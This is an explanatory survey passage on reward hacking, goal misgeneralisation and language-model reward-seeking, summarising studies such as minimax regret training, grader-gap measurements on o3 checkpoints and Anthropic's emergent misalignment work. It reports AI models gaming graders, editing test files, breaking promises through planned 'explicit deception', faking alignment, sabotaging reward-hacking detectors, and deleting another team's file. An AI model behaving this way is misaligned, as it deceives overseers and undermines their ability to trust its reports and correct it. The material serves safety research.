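All the methods so far try to get the most out of a fixed set of feedback. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a way to collect new feedback on the errors that the policy has begun to exploit. It starts from a reward that a person has written and adds a learned correction g:

repaired reward = original reward + g

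Each round trains a policy on the current repaired reward. Raters then compare this policy's behavior with a reference policy's, and the correction is trained on all the comparisons so far. Raters don't need to label errors that the policy doesn't exploit, because the comparisons show only what the policies do. If the self-driving cars have started blocking slip roads, for example, the next comparisons will show them doing so.

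Either raising the score of the better behaviour or lowering the score of the worse one would fix a wrong ranking, so a comparison alone doesn't determine how to correct the reward. The method favours lowering the worse score, since reward hacking usually involves behaviour that scores too high. It also favours leaving both scores unchanged where the original reward already ranked the pair correctly. Both tendencies weaken over the rounds, so the correction can still raise scores that were too low.

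The method guarantees that the final policy is at least as good as the reference policy once a round of training produces the same policy as the round before. By then, raters have compared that policy with the reference policy. If the reference policy were better, their answers would have made the repaired reward favour it, and training would not have chosen the other policy again. This argument requires raters who never err and who judge by regret, comparisons of every possible pair of outcomes, and a correction to the reward that fits every comparison. The experiments didn't meet these conditions, because their simulated raters made random errors and judged by total reward.

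The researchers tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks, with three runs each. It produced better policies than a fixed hand-written reward combined with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties. In every task except traffic control, its lead over each alternative was statistically significant after at least one round. It beat the reference policy in all four tasks and remained competitive when the reference policy was random.

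Repeated feedback did not always help, however. Several competing methods also collected new comparisons each round, but their results fluctuated or got worse as the data grew, because small changes in the reward could produce very different policies. The repair method was less stable with the standard training loss than with its own. With the standard loss, the corrected reward favoured poor actions that the reference policy had taken, only because raters had preferred that policy's behaviour overall.

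These experiments used control tasks and simulated labels, so they don't show how much repeated feedback would improve a language model, or what would happen if the raters had a consistent bias. A repaired reward can also fail again under stronger optimisation. In the insulin task, training on the final reward for longer than in the repair rounds eventually made the policy worse, though in the traffic and pandemic tasks longer training gave the same or better results.

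## Agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward

An agent can earn full reward in training without learning what its designers intended. Suppose a video game rewards an agent for reaching a coin, and every training level has the coin at the right-hand end. An agent that heads for the coin and an agent that simply heads right will earn the same reward. The reward is correct, since the designers do want the agent to reach the coin, but it can't distinguish between the two agents unless the coin is placed somewhere else.

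*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes this precise in a lemma. Suppose the intended goal and a substitute have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some new situation every optimal policy for the substitute does very badly on the intended goal. Training on the intended goal may then produce a highly capable agent that pursues the substitute. The lemma assumes that training could output any capable agent that behaves optimally in training, so it proves that this failure is possible but does not estimate how likely it is. In practice, the outcome depends heavily on which goal a neural network learns more easily.

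### Two ways to fail somewhere new

Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposes measuring robustness along two axes: how well an agent's capabilities hold up in new situations, and how well the goal it pursues still matches the intended one. In an unfamiliar level, an agent that falls into the first pit has failed in capability, while one that clears every pit but runs past the coin has pursued the wrong goal. Both get zero reward, so a single score doesn't distinguish the two failures.

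Under this view, more robustness isn't always better. Mikulik suggests that for some systems we might prefer total confusion in new situations to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. A warehouse robot that loses its bearings will probably stop until someone fetches it. A robot that has learned to take every parcel to bay 4, because all the training parcels belonged there, will misdeliver thousands of them while appearing to work normally. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that incompetence causes accidents, but a competent agent with the wrong goal can steer towards arbitrarily bad outcomes. If its abilities extend to dealing with people, it might also hinder their attempts to shut it down.

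The usual remedies for poor generalisation can therefore backfire. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with two learned components. One predicts what the agent's actions will lead to, and the other scores the predicted outcomes. Better predictions would reduce blunders, but if the scoring component is consistently biased, they would also make the agent better at reaching the wrong outcomes.

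### Whether behaviour can reveal a goal

Critics can object that different combinations of goals and abilities can explain the same behaviour. An agent that runs past a coin may be trying to go right, or it may be trying to collect coins but fail to recognise one in the middle of a level. Any sequence of actions is optimal for some reward, such as one given for exactly those actions, so we could even describe an agent that falls into a pit as having the goal of falling in and achieving it. Mikulik admits that there is no obvious way to measure either of the two axes.

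The axes also overlap. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the distinction a sensible abstraction of behaviour, but points out that evaluating a target is itself a capability, because the agent has to understand whether and how it can reach the target. An agent that misjudges this may choose a bad target because of a gap in its abilities.

Further experiments can distinguish between explanations that fit the first observation equally well. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning is enough to make it perform the task well. If a few extra examples teach the agent to collect displaced coins, it could probably already see and reach them. A reader's comment on Mikulik's note suggests measuring capability by inferring a reward from the agent's behaviour in new situations,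 training a fresh system until it does equally well by that reward, and counting the training steps. A fresh system would need very few steps to learn to fall into a pit, so that behaviour would indicate little capability.

Langosco and colleagues turn the distinction into a statistical test. They compare how probable a path is if it came from an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it is if it came from a "device", a fixed rule that maps observations to moves. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment but the agent explanation fits its path better than the device explanation. They tried the test on scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid. When the path led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent had produced it. When the path wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the probability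 was 7%.

This test requires a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. It also doesn't identify one true goal, but designers usually need only to predict what the agent will do when the coin moves. An experiment that rules out some candidate goals improves that prediction.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning. They adapted games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style environments built to test generalisation by generating new levels automatically. Unless noted otherwise, each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a few layouts.

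| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random reachable place | Generally ignored the coin and ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | A yellow line in a random place | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the yellow gem |
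| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun, the only reward was 10 for getting the coin. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles in the test levels, so their skills had carried over. The coin also had some effect on their behavior, since even agents that had never seen a displaced coin missed it somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible.

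When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it in the test, and a higher percentage helped further. In the maze, agents needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and made the region larger from one experiment to the next. Results improved, but agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led them to the cheese.

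In keys and chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so earning reward depended mostly on finding them. The agent also picked up keys more often than it opened chests, which may have made collecting keys easier to learn as a goal. In the test levels, half of the keys were useless, and collecting them before opening the chests only delayed the reward. Some agents even spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys shown in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

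Agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which they had to cross the line to reach the gem. This is the wrong goal only if the designers wanted the agents to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training reward was the same for either goal.

The agents in CoinRun might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level rather than to go right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going. When two goals fit an agent's behaviour equally well, a follow-up experiment like this one can separate them.

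The wall did affect the training algorithm's critic, which learns to predict future reward and guides the policy's updates. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values to the end of the level than to anywhere else, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the critic's prediction peaked just before the agent passed through. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they shared most of a network and trained on the same reward. A developer who inspected only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

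### An agent that follows the wrong guide

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that, unlike those in the games above, received a signal during testing that something was wrong. It had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, earning reward for each correct visit and losing reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert in the same environment visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

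The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and kept losing reward, although it could observe these losses. The reward was correct throughout, but following the expert had worked so well in training that the agent never needed to learn the rule about the order.

The agent's parameters were fixed during this test. Continued training can solve the problem, but possibly too late. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent that never stopped learning learned to chop down trees for reward, and chopped down all of them before it could learn that leaving some standing would let the forest regrow. The trees eventually grew back and the agent recovered, but if they had been unable to grow back, further training would not have helped. Ngo and colleagues therefore ask whether continued training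 would correct a bad goal before the agent did unacceptable harm.

### Training against the worst level

Adding varied levels works if the designers know what to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a training objective that doesn't require designers to know the substitute goal in advance.

Suppose the coin is at the right-hand end in 99% of training levels and somewhere else in the other 1%. An agent that simply goes right misses the coin whenever it is somewhere else. A policy's regret in a level is the best achievable reward minus the reward the policy gets.

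| Policy | Reward, coin at the end | Reward, coin elsewhere | Average reward in training | Largest regret in any level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go right | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Go to the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average return, but never perfectly. If a shortfall of 0.01 is acceptable, training can produce either policy. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret on any level is smallest. The two policies' largest regrets are 1 and 0, the widest possible gap, and this would be true even if only one level in a million had a displaced coin.

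Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of each half of this example. Let α be the fraction of training levels in which the substitute goal leads to worse behaviour, and let ε be the shortfall that training tolerates, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, some policy passes training and pursues the substitute goal perfectly after deployment. If the two goals call for different behaviour in a fraction β of the deployment levels, and pursuing the substitute can reduce the return by more than C in each of them, the policy's average loss can exceed βC. Like the lemma about shared optimal policies, this theorem shows only that training might produce such a policy.

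The minimax regret theorem limits how much return a policy can lose after deployment. If the agent can see the whole level, a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable will average at most ε below the best possible return, whatever mixture of levels it meets. The smallest achievable value is zero, because such an agent could in principle play every level optimally. The policy's regret is therefore at most ε in each level, and so at most ε on average over any mixture. If the agent can't see everything, the bound has to allow for the regret that no policy could avoid.

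Maximising the worst-case reward would not work as well. Suppose the coin in one level is sealed behind walls. Every policy earns 0 there, so all policies have a worst-case reward of 0 and are equally good under this objective. Their regret in that level is also 0, because no policy could earn more, so minimax regret training can focus on levels where the agent could have done better.

### What happened in the grid worlds

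In practice, a second program (the adversary) looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. Levels with displaced coins have high regret as long as the agent runs past the coins, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds where a mouse moves through a maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner in one and on a dish in another, and the third was a version of keys and chests. They varied the percentage of training levels where the intended goal and the substitute required different behavior, from 0.001% to 10%, and tested the agents on levels of that kind.

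With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner and chest tasks unless at least about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. About 1% was enough in the dish task and 2% in CoinRun, so the required share varies by task.

Adversaries did better in most cases. In the corner task, every adversary tested prevented goal misgeneralisation when 1% of the levels separated the goals, and some did so at lower percentages. The strongest adversary could edit its stored levels to make similar ones, and it used an exact solver to calculate the best possible return. It was robust in all three tasks at every percentage above zero, including one level in 100,000.

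The weaker adversaries failed when revealing levels became too rare, because they had to come across such a level before they could choose it again. When there were no revealing levels, the standard adversaries also failed, but an adversary could still succeed if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The guarantee covers every level the adversary could in theory present, but a real adversary has to find or create the revealing ones.

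Regret was also difficult to estimate. Outside simple mazes, nobody has an exact solver, so the practical version estimated the best possible return in a level as the highest return the agent had ever achieved there. Suppose a level has three chests but the agent has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is the value of two chests. The adversary then has no incentive to choose that level. In keys and chests, the adversary that edited levels and relied on this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Its extra flexibility seems to have hurt, because it could choose levels that only appeared to have high regret.

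The approach also requires a simulator or something similar that can produce situations that distinguish the two goals before deployment. If no accessible situation does, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest other methods, such as having the agent recognise unfamiliar situations and ask an expert.

### Predicting goals from the training history

Designers who can't remove every ambiguity might still predict how an agent will resolve those that remain. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far this is possible for agents trained on one goal and then another, much as commercial models are trained in several stages.

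Brown and Young trained agents to move through small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on a single object. Another 96 began the same way and then went through a second stage of training, usually with a different object. Brown and Young then placed each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, including objects with a colour and shapes that had never been goals, and ran 100 episodes per pair. Training had never required the agents to choose between two objects, so they might have behaved erratically.

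The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, using the same kind of formula as the Bradley-Terry model. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape usually affected the scores more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The scores also depended on the agent's whole history, and agents trained on a second goal still valued features of the first. For instance, an agent trained on blue diamonds and then on crosses continued to pursue blue things and diamonds.

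When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more important and the new feature became less important. A simplified version of Brown and Young's model shows why. In it, an object's value is the sum of a number for its colour and a number for its shape, and all of these numbers start at 0. Training raises the goal's value to 2 by adding the same amount to its colour number and its shape number.

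| Training history | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

After training on red diamonds, the agent already gives a red cross a value of 1 because it is red. Training on red crosses then needs to add only 1 more, which it splits between "red" and "cross". The agent therefore values crosses half as much as it would have without the first stage, though it pursues red crosses just as well. A choice between a blue cross and a red diamond would reveal the difference, but a test on red crosses alone would not.

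Brown and Young's full model, latent policy gradients, works in a similar way. It describes each agent with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. It also allows some features to be learned faster than others, and training on one feature to affect the value of another. To fit the model, they trained more agents, bringing the total to 298. Some of the added agents trained in mazes that also contained an unrewarded distractor object. The table shows the KL divergence (lower is better) between predicted and actual choices for training histories that were not used to fit the model.

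| Prediction based on | Error |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 |
| The last training stage only | 0.207 |
| All stages, ignoring their order | 0.155 |
| All stages in order | 0.153 |

Knowing only the latest goal is clearly not enough. Knowing the order of the training stages added very little here, but it helped more when the researchers fitted the model to agents trained in one stage and used it to predict agents trained in two.

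On the data used to fit it, the full model identified which object an agent would reach more often in 88% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers this to 79%. Some of the remaining error comes from assuming that each object has one fixed score. Even scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices had an error of 0.092, the lowest possible under that assumption. The model closed nearly four fifths of the gap between the error from guessing and this minimum.

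These predictions rely on data from hundreds of similar agents and on knowing in advance that colour and shape are the features that matter. Each training history was run only once, and all the agents used the same small network design and learning algorithm. Nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model, and a developer can't train hundreds of copies to find out how quickly the model learns each feature. Good performance on the latest training goal is weak evidence about which earlier goals remain, and this is the finding most likely to be useful elsewhere.

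### When the reward model generalises wrongly too

In the examples so far, the reward stayed correct in new situations, even if the agent didn't pursue it. A learned reward may itself be wrong in new situations. If raters compare clips only from levels with the coin at the right-hand end, the reward model can learn to reward reaching the end wall and still fit every comparison. The critic in CoinRun shows that this mistake is realistic. It was a network trained to predict reward, and it learned to assign high value to the wall. Shah and colleagues also give a flight-booking example in which the learned reward itself generalises wrongly.

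Minimax regret training would make things worse if the learned reward were wrong in the rare levels that separate the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable there. Suppose instead that the reward model gives a reward of 1 for reaching the end wall, that touching a coin ends the level, and that the coin is in the middle. Under the learned reward, going right has a regret of 0, while going to the coin has a regret of 1. An adversary would choose these levels for their high regret, and the agent would learn to ignore the coin. Developers would need fresh human judgements from the rare levels before training on them heavily. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in such levels and encourage safe behaviour there.

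Errors in the reward can also shape the goal during training. Ngo and colleagues expect policies to learn goals that correlate consistently with reward. If raters often reward false claims that they believe, a policy may learn to be convincing, and it could keep this goal in situations where the raters would have recognised the claims as false. It may even learn to pursue whatever it believes its grader rewards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes more generally that a flawed reward and a failure to generalise can occur together.

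In principle, developers can distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward. Langosco and colleagues note that reward hacking scores well, while goal misgeneralisation scores poorly because the agent is pursuing a different goal. With a learned reward, a high score could also mean that the reward model has made the same mistake as the agent, so people need to judge the behaviour too.

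InstructGPT answered questions about how to commit crimes, and Shah and colleagues conjectured that this was goal misgeneralisation. But the labellers had been told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so some of them might have given such answers a high score. The diagnosis depends on whether they would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the training prompts needed more variety; if not, the labellers needed different instructions.

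## How language models generalise from what was rewarded

The game agents that ran past the coin had learned a substitute for the intended goal. A language model may learn a different substitute, which is to pursue the grader's approval, whatever the grader favours. This is possible because language models have read a great deal about how developers train them and can often infer that something will score their answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this behaviour reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model or checker in training, an evaluator in a safety test, or a monitor after release.

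A reward-seeker and a model that shares its designers' aims behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the designers want. More varied training helped with the coins, but it may not help here, because a reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly earns full reward in every training situation. The two models behave differently only when the grader is mistaken or absent, or when the reward-seeker predicts that the grader will reward something other than what the designers want.

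Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking. A model can learn to skip difficult software tests without any concept of a grader, and a reward-seeker with a good grader may never cheat.

Some models write openly about their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives an example in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Models can also act on beliefs about their graders without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, which found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

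### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark's team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, measured whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is a poor way to change those beliefs, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or treat it as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

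The researchers instead trained the model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers, written as though some claim were true. One set of documents might describe an OpenAI grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and a community of users who prefer ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy was trained on about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about the users. None of the documents showed an AI model obeying either party, because the model could then have imitated it.

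Both copies then write code, and the researchers count how often a feature f, such as a list comprehension, appears:

grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party doesn't − rate of f when the other party wants f and the grader doesn't

If the first copy uses comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is zero if the model ignores both parties and negative if it follows the other party.

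The test includes a second party because an earlier version without one failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and started writing comprehensions. In the same way, a model whose goal is to please users might adopt the grader's preference by inferring that users share it. Documents that put the grader in open conflict with another party rule out this inference, but only for that party. A model that sides with the grader against European law might still be doing so to please users.

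The study measures changes in log-odds instead of percentage points when it averages over several tasks. A rise from 90% to 99% and a rise from 46% to 55% are both 9 points, but the first multiplies the odds by 11 and the second by 1.4. Log-odds therefore still show a change when a model already uses a feature almost always or almost never.

### The trend over an o3 training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run trained only capabilities, not safety, so its results don't describe the public version of o3.

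The researchers tested three coding style choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or stopping when one occurs. For each choice, they set up conflicts between every pair drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Testing each conflict in both directions required 36 separately trained copies per checkpoint.

The average gap in the grader's favour across 14 coding evaluations rose from the early to the late checkpoints against all three opponents. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to everything it read. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise. On two other evaluations, one of them built from real programming exercises, it was smaller and didn't appear for every opponent.

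A preference for double quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the work without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

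| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model loyal to the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a striking example, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then added that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass, called its plan "explicit deception", and went ahead with it.

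The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so it had not learned to lie from them. Its behaviour changed because it came to believe that the grader rewards honesty. In a second task, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, the gap was again small early in training and large late in training.

### Checks on models with known aims

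Nobody knew in advance what o3 was pursuing, so the researchers also tried the method on models whose aims they had set. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three. The version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points on comprehensions. On three other evaluations, however, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. That is plausible, but the method's clearest miss still favoured the grader, the direction in which a false alarm would matter most.

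A better check came from two models that the researchers hadn't trained. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had rewarded gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 for passing unit tests until both learned to edit the test files. The average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheats, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi. Redwood already had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply. The documents were also about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which were less relevant to Kimi.

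The invented documents never mentioned editing test files. A model that had learned only to edit test files would have had no reason to change its quotation marks or its loops, so this one seems to have learned something broader about satisfying graders.

The researchers also considered whether later o3 checkpoints might absorb documents better, or reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them. They concluded that neither explained the trend.

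### What the gap leaves open

The grader gap can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid low scores, which lead to retraining that would change some other goal. Both models would behave differently if their beliefs about the grader changed. If the grader lost its power, only the first would still have a reason to please it.

A small gap is also hard to interpret. It could mean that the model isn't optimising for its grader's approval, or that the documents didn't teach it the invented facts well enough for it to use them. The researchers revised their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, and models that could recall the facts when asked often failed to use them in complicated tasks.

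The documents for one party might also be more convincing than those for another. Højmark and colleagues argue that this could distort the gap at a single checkpoint but not the change in the gap between checkpoints. This holds only if the distortion stays about the same throughout training, which is likely but not certain. The trend comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The method may also stop working on models that can detect implanted beliefs.

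### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Learning to exploit a grader can also change how a model behaves in other situations. In November 2025, Anthropic's MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They took a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat on programming tasks, using synthetic documents in some experiments and the prompt in others. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to make the program exit with a success code before any tests had run.

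The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. Its scores also worsened on all six tests of wider misbehaviour, starting at about the time successful cheating passed 2% of training episodes. The model pretended to be aligned, cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and sabotaged work. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect reward hacking, it tried to weaken that code 12% of the time.

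Neither reading about cheating nor the coding practice caused the rise in misbehaviour. The documents alone didn't increase it, and misbehaviour scores didn't rise in a comparison run that used the same environments but penalised cheating.

Three changes to training reduced the misalignment. The comparison run suggests that preventing the cheating worked. More varied safety training worked better than ordinary safety training on chat conversations, which made the model behave well in chats but left it misaligned when it acted as an agent. The third change, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

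The success of inoculation suggests that the meaning of the cheating affects generalisation more than the act itself does. A model that cheats against its developers' wishes may learn that it is the kind of system that defies them, but it does not learn this if it cheats with permission. Højmark and colleagues explain this in terms of graders, saying that permission narrows the gap between what the developers say they want and what they reward. They add that inoculation is only a partial fix and can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

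Anthropic chose environments that it knew to be vulnerable and told the model how to exploit them, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often. Other experiments give mixed evidence on how far cheating spreads. The forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training GPT-4.1 to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. The model's rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. But all the tasks were synthetic and similarly built, which makes transfer between them easier. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* covers four games that differ more from one another and have built-in loopholes. It concludes that exploits transfer between them in "structured but limited ways".

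### When good behaviour spreads

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment at OpenAI that tested whether good habits can spread as bad ones do. The researchers wrote synthetic conversations that each called for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, in one of twelve domains. Each conversation came with criteria for grading the reply. In one, a user about to publish an article on Crohn's disease asks whether a study that the model cited earlier exists, and a good reply retracts the claim.

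These conversations made up 5% of the training data for one model, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. A comparison model had the same starting point and amount of computation, but trained only on the standard mixture. The first model scored better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average score over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

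To test transfer more strictly, the researchers limited the special 5% to health conversations. The resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, its score for good behaviour rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large gain that still left plenty of cheating. The 3.7-point improvement on a general test of misalignment could easily have been due to chance.

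The conversations alone didn't produce these gains. When the researchers kept the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly, whereas rewarding the traits had improved seven of them.

The trained model was also harder to corrupt. A prompt to give bad medical advice lowered its average score on health evaluations from 0.455 to 0.336, while the comparison model's score fell from 0.395 to 0.144. Both models responded equally well to a prompt that asked for careful advice. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained models on bad medical advice. On a set of alignment questions, the score of a model that had never been through reinforcement learning fell by 0.46, and that of the model with the beneficial traits fell by 0.07. They point out that this comparison doesn't show that the traits made the difference, because any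 extensive reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, 2026) also describes training that carried over to unfamiliar situations. Older Claude models trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas almost stopped misbehaving in a test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training on examples that resembled the test raised the test score but didn't improve the results of separate audits.

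That last result fits a less hopeful remark from the same company. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts. OpenAI's data also partly support this view. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of many OpenAI models on different alignment evaluations and found an average correlation of only about 0.11, so a model that does well on one evaluation is only slightly more likely to do well on another. Broad improvement is possible, but developers can't assume it from one good result.

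Neither set of improvements shows why the models behaved better. OpenAI's training rewarded replies that met written criteria for honesty and caution. A model could have become more honest, or it could have learned that graders reward honesty and that many situations are graded. Either change would raise scores on dozens of evaluations. Measuring the grader gap before and after training would help distinguish these explanations.

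### Why the newest models cheat less

In the summer of 2026, leading models cheated often in some tests. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model that METR, a non-profit evaluator, had tested on its usual agent set-up. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in a British government study had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The same month, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reported that 37.1% of the passes came from cheating when 22 models were tested on another set of cybersecurity tasks.

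Results from December look much better for some developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security start-up, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of files, deleted a large file that another team was still using. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) supplies the rates for the Claude and Grok models in this table:

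| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google's two newer models did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and GPT-6.2 Sol looks very different from the GPT-5.6 Sol that METR tested. But METR and Gray Swan used different tasks, so their results don't directly measure a decline in cheating. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario.

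Whatever their cause, low cheating rates benefit anyone who uses these agents on similar work, but it is less clear how far they extend to other work. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Training may suppress cheating mainly on tasks that the model can solve honestly.

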